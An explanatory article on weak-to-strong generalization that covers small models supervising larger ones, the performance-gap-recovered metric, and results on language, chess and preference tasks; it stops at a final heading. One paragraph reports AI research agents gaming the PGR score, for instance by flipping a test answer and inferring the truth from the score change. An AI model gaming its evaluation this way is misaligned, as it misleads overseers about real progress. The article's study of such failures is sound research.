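# Weak-to-Strong Generalization and Student Size: When Larger Models Outgrow Their Supervisors' Errors

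## How a weak model is used to train a stronger one

In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model (the supervisor) labels a set of examples, a larger model (the student) trains on those labels, and the student often becomes more accurate than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from the OpenAI team that named the pattern, reported the first large set of experiments on it and found that the effect of student size depends on the task. On language tasks, larger students closed more of the gap between their supervisor's performance and their own best performance. On chess puzzles they closed less of it, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students of every size closed little of it.

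The experiments stand in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Developers steer today's chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The assistant would therefore be trained on ratings that contain mistakes. OpenAI called the task of aligning such a model "superalignment".

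Nobody could directly study a person supervising a superhuman model in 2023, so the team used a scaled-down version in which a small model replaces the person and an ordinary large model replaces the superhuman one. The supervisor is still less capable than the student, but the researchers have the right answers and can measure what the student learned. They can also repeat the experiment with any pair of models on any task that has an answer key, without recruiting human raters.

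The reason to hope that the student can be more accurate than its labels is that a large model already has most of the relevant ability. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only have to indicate which of its abilities the task calls for, and flawed labels might do that well enough. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the study, framed the open question as whether the strong model would follow the supervisor's underlying intent or imitate its errors.

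### The three training runs

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. In finetuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples from one task. All the models in the main experiments start as base models.

Burns and colleagues split a dataset of science questions, each paired with a proposed answer that is either right or wrong, in half. They kept all items about the same question in the same half, then carried out three finetuning runs.

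1. A small model finetunes on the first half with ground truth, the labels that the researchers treat as correct. This makes it the weak supervisor. It then predicts answers for the second half, and those predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
2. A large model finetunes on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the ground truth. This is the strong student. If the researchers use the ordinary training objective and make no attempt to correct for errors, the procedure is naive finetuning.
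3. A fresh copy of the same large model finetunes on ground truth. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do if its labels were right.

The supervisor has to label examples outside its own training set. Models partly memorize what they train on, so the supervisor's predictions on the first half would overstate its real ability and hide many of the mistakes that the experiment is meant to study. The researchers score all three models against ground truth on a separate test set.

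The ceiling run uses correct labels, which no one would have when supervising a future superhuman model. Burns and colleagues also relied on such labels during development, checking their methods against them many times. To partly guard against tuning their methods to those labels, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

Weak labels come in two forms. A hard label is a bare answer, such as "correct". A soft label is a probability, such as 0.9 that the answer is correct, and so it also carries the supervisor's confidence. The usual training objective for both is cross-entropy, a number that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the label. If the label gives probability q to "correct" and the student gives p, the cross-entropy is

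−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer that is wrong. A student that also outputs 0.9 has a loss of about 0.33. A student that outputs 0.1, and so has the right answer, has a loss of about 2.08. Training adjusts the student to lower its loss, so every confident mistake in the weak labels pushes the student toward repeating it.

Later researchers have kept this method. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the same three runs as the standard pipeline and then modifies it.

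### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarize the three scores in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as it would if trained on ground truth gets 1. PGR can also fall outside this range. In this example, a student scoring 58% would get −0.1.

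PGR becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score, because the formula then divides by a very small number. If the supervisor scores 79%, the student 79.5% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is again 0.5. But on a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size could put the student's measured score at 78.2% or 80.8%, and PGR at −0.8 or 1.8. With the 20-point gap of the first example, the same error moves PGR by less than 0.07. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores have measurement errors too, so when the gap is tiny, even the sign of the denominator is uncertain.

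Sometimes the supervisor already scores about as well as the ceiling, which leaves no gap for the student to recover. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. On four of its 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, so the group excluded those four from its later comparisons. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the pair of models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly because the gap between them was large.

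PGR is harder to interpret across students of different sizes, because a larger student usually has a higher ceiling. With a supervisor at 60%, a student that scores 70% under a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of 0.5. A larger student that scores 72% under a ceiling of 90% is more accurate, but its PGR is only 0.4. A falling PGR can therefore mean either that larger students are getting worse or that they are improving more slowly than their ceilings.

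PGR is also easy to optimize because it is a single score. Wen and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, set nine AI agents to raise PGR on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and their best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. But the agents also found ways to raise the score that did not involve learning from weak labels. One was to flip the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and infer the correct answer from the change in PGR. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. A high PGR is good evidence about the dataset and models that produced it, but weaker evidence about others.

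### What the student could learn

Weak labels do not determine what the student learns from them. Imagine a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It goes mostly by cheerful and gloomy words, so it gets sarcastic reviews wrong. A large model that trains on its labels could come away with any of these:

- **The intended concept.** The student judges whether the reviewer liked the film. It contradicts its labels on the sarcastic reviews, and it is right to.
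- **A prediction of the supervisor.** The student works out which label the small model would give, sarcasm errors included.
- **Some other concept that already comes naturally to it.** The student might judge whether the film has a good reputation, which it picked up in pretraining and which fits most of the labels. It departs from the supervisor here too, but its departures need not be correct.

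The concern that a model will learn to predict its supervisor predates the weak-to-strong experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system's internal model of the world may contain the fact that a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks fine. Its developers train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions about the situation, on human answers. The reporter could be a "direct translator", which turns the system's internal information into plain answers, or a "human simulator", which computes what a person would believe after seeing the video. In easy cases the two give identical answers, so their loss on the training data is the same. Once people make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it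 reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not.

Burns and colleagues think their setup may understate the danger that a student will imitate its supervisor's errors. A future model that has read a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, whereas nothing in a large language model's pretraining specifically teaches it to predict a smaller model's errors. Imitation may therefore be harder for today's students than for the future models the experiments are meant to represent, which may make today's results look better.

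The student might also learn some other natural concept. This possibility gets less attention, but it follows from the same reasoning that makes weak-to-strong learning look hopeful. EleutherAI compares the student's pretraining to a prior in Bayesian statistics, the weight each hypothesis carries before any data come in. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student can still learn the truth if its prior favors the truth strongly enough. However, the prior may not favor the concept the researchers had in mind. EleutherAI also tried having a student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. The group notes that repeating this many times might lead to whatever function is most salient to the model (most readily available in its internal representations), even if it has nothing to do with the task.

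### Why a perfect fit would recover nothing

The training objective favors imitation. Cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the labels, so the student cannot change it. The other measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A large enough student that fits unlimited examples perfectly will therefore output the supervisor's probabilities on every input. It will make exactly the same mistakes as the supervisor, so its accuracy will be the same and PGR will be zero.

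Actual training runs stop well short of that. Burns and colleagues trained on limited data, for one to five passes depending on the task. Any improvement over the supervisor comes from the student not fitting its labels completely, and depends on how it departs from them. This makes the effect of student size hard to predict. A larger model has more capacity to copy its supervisor, including its errors, which should lower PGR, but it also has more knowledge of the task from pretraining, which should raise its accuracy.

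The argument assumes that the supervisor's mistakes depend on the input. If a random tenth of the hard labels were flipped instead, the errors would have no pattern to learn, and a student with enough data would do best by predicting the true answer. Most research on training with faulty labels began with something like this easier case. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey first posted in 2020, reports that work on robust losses and loss correction largely assumed errors independent of the input, although a test on a popular real-world dataset showed that its errors did depend on the input. A weak model's errors do too, because it fails on the examples that are hard for it, so weak-to-strong learning is among the harder cases of learning from faulty labels.

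### Where the method came from

Training one model on another's outputs comes from knowledge distillation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes how to train a small model on a large model's soft predictions, along with true labels where available. Weak-to-strong training instead uses a weaker model's predictions to train a stronger one, and withholds the true labels from the student. A few earlier projects trained students at least as capable as their teachers, but Burns and colleagues point out that those students started from random weights and had access to true labels.

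The experimental design resembles "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra suggested picking a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality results from the model, and the experts only check the results, taking no part in the training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tried a version in which non-experts questioned a chatbot to answer hard test questions, and found that it worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who direct an AI to write software that they cannot check themselves. In the weak-to-strong version, the small model takes the place of the non-experts and the ground truth takes the place of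 the experts. The main difference is that sandwiching experiments usually try to improve the supervisor's judgment, while the basic weak-to-strong experiment leaves the labels as they are and relies on the student to generalize beyond them.

### The scope of the 2023 study

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest model used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The family does not include the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the study is a small member of the family with roughly GPT-2's ability. This range of sizes let the team keep the supervisor fixed and test how results changed with larger students.

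They did this on three types of task. The first was 22 public language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, with soft labels from the supervisor. The second was chess puzzles, where the student had to produce the best next move and was given a hard label, the single move the supervisor rated most likely. The third was reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. For this the team again used soft labels, on OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT.

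## Language tasks, where recovery grew with student size

Burns and colleagues used 22 public datasets for their language tasks, covering ethical judgments, commonsense reasoning, sentiment, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and other skills. They turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions by showing the model a question with one of its options and asking whether the option was correct. They kept as many wrong options as right ones for each question. If one answer still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped items until both answers were equally common. A model that guesses therefore scores 50% on every task, and a supervisor can't look accurate by always answering "no".

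Each training run made two passes through the data (two epochs), with settings that the team had tuned on only eight of the 22 datasets. In the weak-to-strong runs, the team also used early stopping, which meant keeping the version of the student that did best on a separate validation set. That set had only weak labels, as it would for people supervising a superhuman model, so the team kept the version that agreed most with the supervisor, which was not necessarily the most accurate one.

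### Results of naive finetuning in 2023

Students beat their supervisors at almost every combination of sizes. PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than its supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. In the hardest case, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, PGR was about 25%. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap.

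PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The second trend is more surprising because a larger student gets the same labels from the same supervisor but has a higher ceiling, and so a larger gap to recover. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%. A student with a ceiling of 80% and a PGR of 0.3 scores 66%, while a larger student with a ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 0.5 scores 75%. The larger student is ten points more accurate when trained on ground truth and nine points more accurate when trained on weak labels, so it keeps almost all of its advantage. If it had used its extra capacity mainly to copy the supervisor, its score would have moved toward 60%.

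The PGR figures are medians across the 22 datasets, which limits the influence of datasets with tiny gaps but hides large differences between tasks. On some datasets, larger models did worse even when they trained on ground truth. Burns and colleagues plotted every dataset separately but replaced the names with numbers for confidentiality, so other researchers can't look up which kinds of task followed the median trend.

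### A replication with one pair of open models

In its replication, EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. These were OpenAI's 22, with the science question dataset SciQ split into versions with and without a supporting passage, plus two more. The group trained the models for three epochs with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It scored them by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" item higher than a randomly chosen "no" item.

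PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to recover. The supervisor and student came from different companies, so the effect does not depend on the two models sharing an architecture and pretraining data, as OpenAI's did. EleutherAI's default training objective added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, so the runs were not strictly naive, but the group found only weak evidence that this term helped.

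Training fresh copies of Llama 3 8B on the student's labels brought no consistent gain, even after two rounds. In principle it could have helped, because a fresh copy that imitated the first student perfectly would match it, and one that imitated it imperfectly might do better, just as the first student improved on its supervisor. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. The first student's mistakes may also be especially easy for the fresh copy to learn, since both start from the same pretrained model.

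A single pair of models can show that a student beats its supervisor, but not whether a larger student would beat it by more. Testing that requires training students of several sizes with the same supervisor. The gap between EleutherAI's two models is also fairly small. By the group's rule of thumb, pretraining compute grows with the square of parameter count, so its student, with 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor, had about 256 times the compute. The largest compute gap in OpenAI's study was a factor of about ten million.

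Wen and colleagues also used a single pair, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base, and most standard methods reached a PGR of only about 20% on their chat, mathematics and coding tasks. They tried to remove shortcuts from these tasks, for example by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty. High recovery on the public datasets therefore doesn't mean a student will do as well on other classification tasks, even ones with clear right answers.

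### How much the student could do before training

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students of several sizes from two families of open models, OLMo2 and Qwen3, using the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. They mainly study a method for filtering out unreliable labels, but for comparison they also trained students on randomly chosen weak labels, which amounts to naive finetuning. The tasks were five multiple-choice datasets, four on science (OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and SciQ) and one on everyday social situations (SocialIQA).

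Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a score that they call Recovery:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student).

PGR measures improvement over the supervisor's accuracy, whereas recovery measures improvement over the student's accuracy before training on any weak labels. The two can differ greatly, as the table shows. Accuracies are percentages, averaged over the five benchmarks.

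| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Untrained student | Naive finetuning | Ground truth | Recovery | PGR (calculated here) | PGR of the untrained student (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 48% | 85% | 72% |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 12% | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 86% | 96% | 74% |
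| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 76% | 92% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 82% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 87% | 97% | 78% |

OLMo2-13B reached a PGR of 83%, but little of that came from weak supervision. Training on the weak labels raised its score by less than a point, from 73.8% to 74.7%, and its PGR would have been 81% without any training.

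A little algebra connects the two scores. If u is the PGR of the untrained student, then

PGR = u + (1 − u) × Recovery.

Training on weak labels affects only the second term. For Qwen3-14B, u is 78%, so its PGR would have been 78% even if the weak labels had been useless. The labels did help, with a Recovery of 87%, but PGR alone could not have shown that. u also tends to rise with student size, from 72% to 81% between the two OLMo2 students and, less steadily, from 74% to 78% across the Qwen3 students. PGR can therefore grow with student size even if the weak labels contribute nothing.

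The low Recovery of OLMo2-13B comes mostly from OpenBookQA, where naive finetuning cut its accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while finetuning on ground truth raised it to 80.0%. Despite the drop, PGR on that benchmark is 45% (calculated here), because the supervisor scored only 33.4%. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, Recovery is about 70% for OLMo2-13B and 68% for OLMo2-7B (also calculated here), so the table is poor evidence that larger students generally gain less from weak labels. The supervisor's low accuracy can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on OpenBookQA, because the supervisor also scored 33.4% on ARC-Challenge, where naive finetuning raised OLMo2-13B from 70.2% to 72.6%.

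OpenBookQA is also one of the four datasets that EleutherAI excluded because all of its models were nearly perfect on them. Those scores seem inconsistent with the newer results, in which Qwen3-0.6B answers only 47.8% of OpenBookQA questions correctly even after training on ground truth. EleutherAI's yes-or-no version of the dataset probably contained something that revealed the answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained the two supervisors on their own labels. OLMo2-1B improved from 43.1% to 49.0%, close to the 49.6% it reached with ground truth. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 52.6% to 59.2%, compared with 61.9% with ground truth. A model can't learn new facts from its own answers, so most of this improvement probably comes from practice with the task's format. Some of the larger students' gains may also come from this practice, so even a high Recovery does not necessarily show that the supervisor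 taught them much about which answers are right.

The 2023 trend does not clearly reappear in these results. PGR stays between 92% and 97% for the Qwen3 students and slips from 85% to 83% for the OLMo2 students. But these scores leave little room for a rise, and they are high partly because of the experiment's design. In OpenAI's study, the supervisor had trained on ground truth before it produced labels. Here it was a base model without that training, which lowers the starting point for PGR. Qwen3-0.6B would have scored 61.9% instead of 52.6% if it had trained on ground truth first. The ceiling models also trained on at most 2,000 examples per benchmark, and more data might have raised the ceiling.

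### When the student starts below its supervisor

A small supervisor that has been finetuned can start out ahead of a larger, untrained student. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, finetuned four supervisors of one to three billion parameters and paired each with three students of seven to nine billion, on 15 of the tasks from the 2023 study. The untrained students averaged 75.1%, below their supervisors' 79.2%. After training on the weak labels with OpenAI's confidence loss, the students averaged 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. That gives a PGR of 46% and a Recovery of 66% (both calculated here).

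PGR is the stricter score here because an untrained student would have a negative PGR. The students ended up more accurate than their supervisors and more accurate than they had been before training, so their PGR of 46% is better evidence for weak supervision than OLMo2-13B's 83%.

Goel and colleagues also looked for knowledge that students had picked up from their supervisors, using test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model, trained on ground truth, got wrong. Students trained on weak labels answered 42.2% of these correctly. Goel and colleagues conclude that weak labels can pass on knowledge as well as draw out what the student already has. Some of the 42.2% may be chance, since two training runs of the same model will disagree on borderline questions. The students scored 71.9% on questions where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, so drawing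 out existing knowledge still appears to matter more.

OpenAI also trained its supervisors on ground truth, so its results don't have the artificially low starting point of the newer table. But its main plots for the language tasks show only the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, not the untrained student. In a separate test on seven of the tasks, the largest models did far better than smaller ones with only a prompt. Part of the rise in PGR with student size may therefore come from what larger models could already do. The students' accuracy is real either way, but if a prompt could have produced most of it, the experiment gives less evidence about how well weak labels would work on a task where prompting fails.

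### Other experiments that vary student size

Training length also affects the size trend. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports experiments in which Pythia-70M supervised students with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. With more epochs, the accuracy of all three students fell toward the supervisor's. GPT-2-XL also overfitted to the labels of the much smaller GPT-2-Base, which the study attributes to the larger model's greater capacity. OpenAI trained its language students for at most two epochs and allowed early stopping, so the advantage of larger students might shrink or disappear with longer training on the same labels.

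In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a method that combines several weak supervisors into one. Following OpenAI's design, they trained many pairs of Pythia models on school-level science and reasoning questions. The method improved on a single supervisor across the range of sizes, and on yes-or-no science questions some students matched their ceilings. The exceptions were models too small to learn anything meaningful from the task, so a student seems to need some minimum ability before better labels can help it.

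A weak teacher can also make a larger student worse when the training task is predicting text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) studies distillation during pretraining, where the student learns partly from a teacher's predictions of the next token (word fragment). All teachers and students trained on 50 billion tokens, so only their sizes differed. Smaller teachers still helped larger students on downstream tasks and on text unlike the training data. On text like the training data, they helped less as the student grew, and every smaller teacher made the eight-billion-parameter student worse. These students were learning language in general, while OpenAI's had already finished pretraining and had to learn a single yes-or-no task, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2023 trend. It does show that a larger student doesn't always get more from the same weak teacher.

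OpenAI's larger models had both more parameters and far more pretraining compute, so the 2023 trend mixes the effects of the two. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated them by keeping student size fixed and varying how far pretraining had progressed. Their students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points in pretraining. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would find more helpful or less harmful. They left each student's existing weights unchanged and trained only a simple output layer on the weak labels.

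The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia-6.9B, failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions beat it, and their accuracy rose and then leveled off. All versions of a model have the same number of parameters, so a large parameter count is not enough for weak-to-strong learning to work. Yao and colleagues used preference data rather than the 22 language datasets, but their result suggests that OpenAI's larger students may have done better partly because of what they learned in pretraining.

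## Chess puzzles, where recovery shrank with student size

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that larger students with the same supervisor recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the language trend. Experiments with open models in 2026 show something similar in one model family but not in another, so the decline may have had more to do with the models and training than with chess.

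### Predicting the best move

The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Each one has a position from a game and the sequence of best moves that solves it. The model is given a written record of the game up to that position and has to predict the first move of the solution. In one easy example, White has just moved a rook to a square that Black's queen attacks. The right answer is to take the rook with the queen. A bishop can then take the queen, but Black's rook then gives checkmate.

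The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with the correct moves, then labeled another 50,000 for the student. All models were tested on 5,000 more. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so random guessing is right only a few percent of the time, compared with 50% on the language tasks. Students trained on the supervisor's hard labels for five passes without early stopping, whereas they trained for at most two passes on the language tasks.

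The models' pretraining data already included chess games in the same notation, but only from players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. Those records contain the moves people played, which are not always the best ones. Finetuning therefore had to turn a model that predicts what a good player would do into one that finds the best move.

### Recovery by student size in 2023

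For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and accuracy stayed roughly flat regardless of student size. With a larger supervisor and a student not much bigger than it, PGR could exceed 40%, so weak supervision did work on chess, but only across small gaps in size.

Recovery fell partly because the ceilings rose, but the students' accuracy also leveled off, and Burns and colleagues thought accuracy might eventually decline as students got larger.

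Some students with much weaker supervisors also did worse after finetuning on the supervisor's labels than before it. The team measured accuracy before finetuning by giving each model the game record and asking for the next move, and larger models did better at this. A student that fell below this baseline had lost some of the chess ability it started with, even if its PGR was positive.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller students did, so closer copying does not explain why recovery shrank. In chess, a student can reject its supervisor's wrong move and still choose another wrong move, so less agreement does not necessarily mean more accuracy.

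### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

Since small steps worked and large ones did not, the team tried replacing one large step with several small ones. This is called bootstrapping. Each chain used two models of intermediate size:

1. The weak supervisor labels 50,000 puzzles, and a somewhat larger model finetunes on those labels.
2. That model labels 50,000 new puzzles, and a larger model finetunes on them.
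3. The larger model labels another 50,000 new puzzles, and the final student finetunes on them.

As in the basic method, each model labels only puzzles that it did not train on.

Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of flattening as it had under direct training. Preliminary experiments found only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues attribute this difference to how PGR varies with the size gap between supervisor and student. PGR was much higher for small gaps on chess, higher for large gaps on language tasks, and about the same for both on reward modeling.

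Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, and the three larger models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%.

| PGR of the single large step | PGR of each small step | Final accuracy, single step | Final accuracy, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 (similar to chess) | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 (similar to language tasks) | 42.5% | 42.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 (similar to reward modeling) | 24.5% | 28.4% |

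The last row predicts a small gain that the team did not find. The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a student trained on weak labels is as easy to improve on as a supervisor trained on ground truth. A weakly trained student has already corrected some of its supervisor's mistakes, and those that remain may be ones the next model is also likely to learn. EleutherAI's experiments fit this explanation, since fresh copies of a student did not consistently improve when trained on its labels.

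Bootstrapping also failed to help in a newer experiment on mathematics. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own solutions, and training rewards it for each token to which the teacher assigns high probability. The teachers had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. At peak accuracy, every larger student outperformed its smaller teacher. But every bootstrapped chain had a lower peak than direct training from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers were more accurate than that one.

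Bao and colleagues also found, in their fitted equations, that a student gains more from the smaller of two equally accurate teachers. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how much a student can gain from it, and a chain that produces more accurate supervisors may not produce a better final student. However, their setup is quite different from the chess one, because the teacher responds to the student's own attempts instead of supplying fixed labels, and direct training already worked well, so bootstrapping had less room to improve results.

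### Training only on easy puzzles

A weak supervisor is more likely to be right about easy puzzles than hard ones. Even if developers could discard all the supervisor's mistakes, the student would be left with mostly easy examples. Burns and colleagues ran a separate test with correct labels to see how much a model can learn from easy examples.

Lichess gives every puzzle an Elo rating by treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the solver. The team trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They then tested the models on all puzzles and on hard puzzles rated above 2000.

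Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy above that of the untrained models, even with the rating cutoff at 800. The benefit extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but not to the hard puzzles, where some models did slightly worse than before. The ratings are an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model, because they reflect how people do on the whole solution, while the models had to find only the first move.

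These models had no wrong labels to copy, but they still failed to improve on the hardest puzzles. Removing a weak supervisor's errors may therefore not be enough for a student to reach its ceiling on hard examples.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

The 2023 team also tried to filter out bad labels by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped on both language tasks and chess when the labels were very bad, for instance about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once label accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

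Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose multiple-choice results appear in the previous section, use a small neural network to judge the labels instead. They call it a neural trust function. It works like this on chess:

1. The supervisor reads a puzzle and writes a move.
2. The researchers save the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer computes as it writes the end of the move.
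3. The trust function reads this hidden state and outputs a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the move is correct.
4. After scoring a large pool of puzzles, the researchers keep the 50,000 labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

The trust function learns from puzzles with known answers. For each one, its target is 1 if the supervisor's move matches the answer and 0 otherwise. It does not need answers for the puzzles the student trains on.

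With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, the trust function separated correct moves from wrong ones with an ROC AUC of 0.91, and about 95% of the labels it kept were correct. In a separate test, the AUC was 0.96 with the hidden state from the end of the move and 0.74 with the hidden state from the end of the prompt, before the supervisor had written anything. Most of the useful information is therefore about the particular move, not just about how hard the puzzle looks.

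The main drawback of a trust function is that it needs labeled data. In the same test, 100 labeled puzzles gave an AUC of 0.76, 1,000 gave 0.84 and 50,000 gave 0.96. The supervisor needed another 10,000 labeled puzzles before it could reliably write a move at all. Someone with 50,000 correct labels could also train the student on them directly, as the ground-truth comparison does. A trust function also does not carry over to a very different task. One trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than chance.

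### Results on open models in 2026

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students from the OLMo2 and Qwen3 families on Lichess puzzles. Each student made one pass through 50,000 examples. For naive finetuning, the researchers chose these examples at random from the weakly labeled data. The table shows accuracy in percent, followed by PGR.

| Supervisor (accuracy) | Student | Naive finetuning | Filtered labels | Ground truth | PGR, naive (calculated here) | PGR, filtered (calculated here) |
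|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 67% | 97% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 35% | 52% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 46% | 108% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 94% | 115% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 68% | 97% |
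| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 89% | 103% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% | 113% |

With naive finetuning, the OLMo2 results somewhat resemble those from 2023. PGR drops from 67% for the 1B student to 35% for the 7B student, then rises slightly to 38% for the 13B student. But the 1B student is the same size as its supervisor, so the comparison among larger students includes only two models. The strongest resemblance to 2023 is that the extra size helped so little. The 7B and 13B students scored about the same as the 1B model trained on ground truth.

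In the Qwen3 family, PGR falls from 94% to 68% between the 1.7B and 4B students, then climbs to 95% for the 14B student. The 4B model scored 38.7% when trained on 25,000 correctly labeled puzzles but 36.3% with 50,000, so its ceiling is uncertain by at least a couple of points, and small differences in PGR may not mean much. Using the higher score would lower its PGR to 63%, but this uncertainty is much too small to explain the rise to 95%. Recovery on chess therefore does not have to shrink with student size, as it did in 2023.

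The published Recovery scores can't be compared with the 2023 results. Every untrained model here scored 0%, often because it failed to write a valid move, so OLMo2-13B's Recovery of 70% corresponds to a PGR of only 38%.

The setup also lowers PGR in these experiments, because the supervisor trained on 10,000 puzzles and the ceiling models on 50,000, whereas in 2023 both trained on 50,000. The accuracy of the Qwen3 labels is also unclear. The supervisor scored 6.9% on the test puzzles, which suggests that about 93% of the naive students' labels were wrong, but the labels on the trust function's own test puzzles were probably right more than 6.9% of the time. The function's average squared error on those puzzles was 0.113. If only 6.9% of the labels had been right, giving every label a score of 0.069 would have produced a lower error of 0.064.

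### How filtered labels beat correct ones

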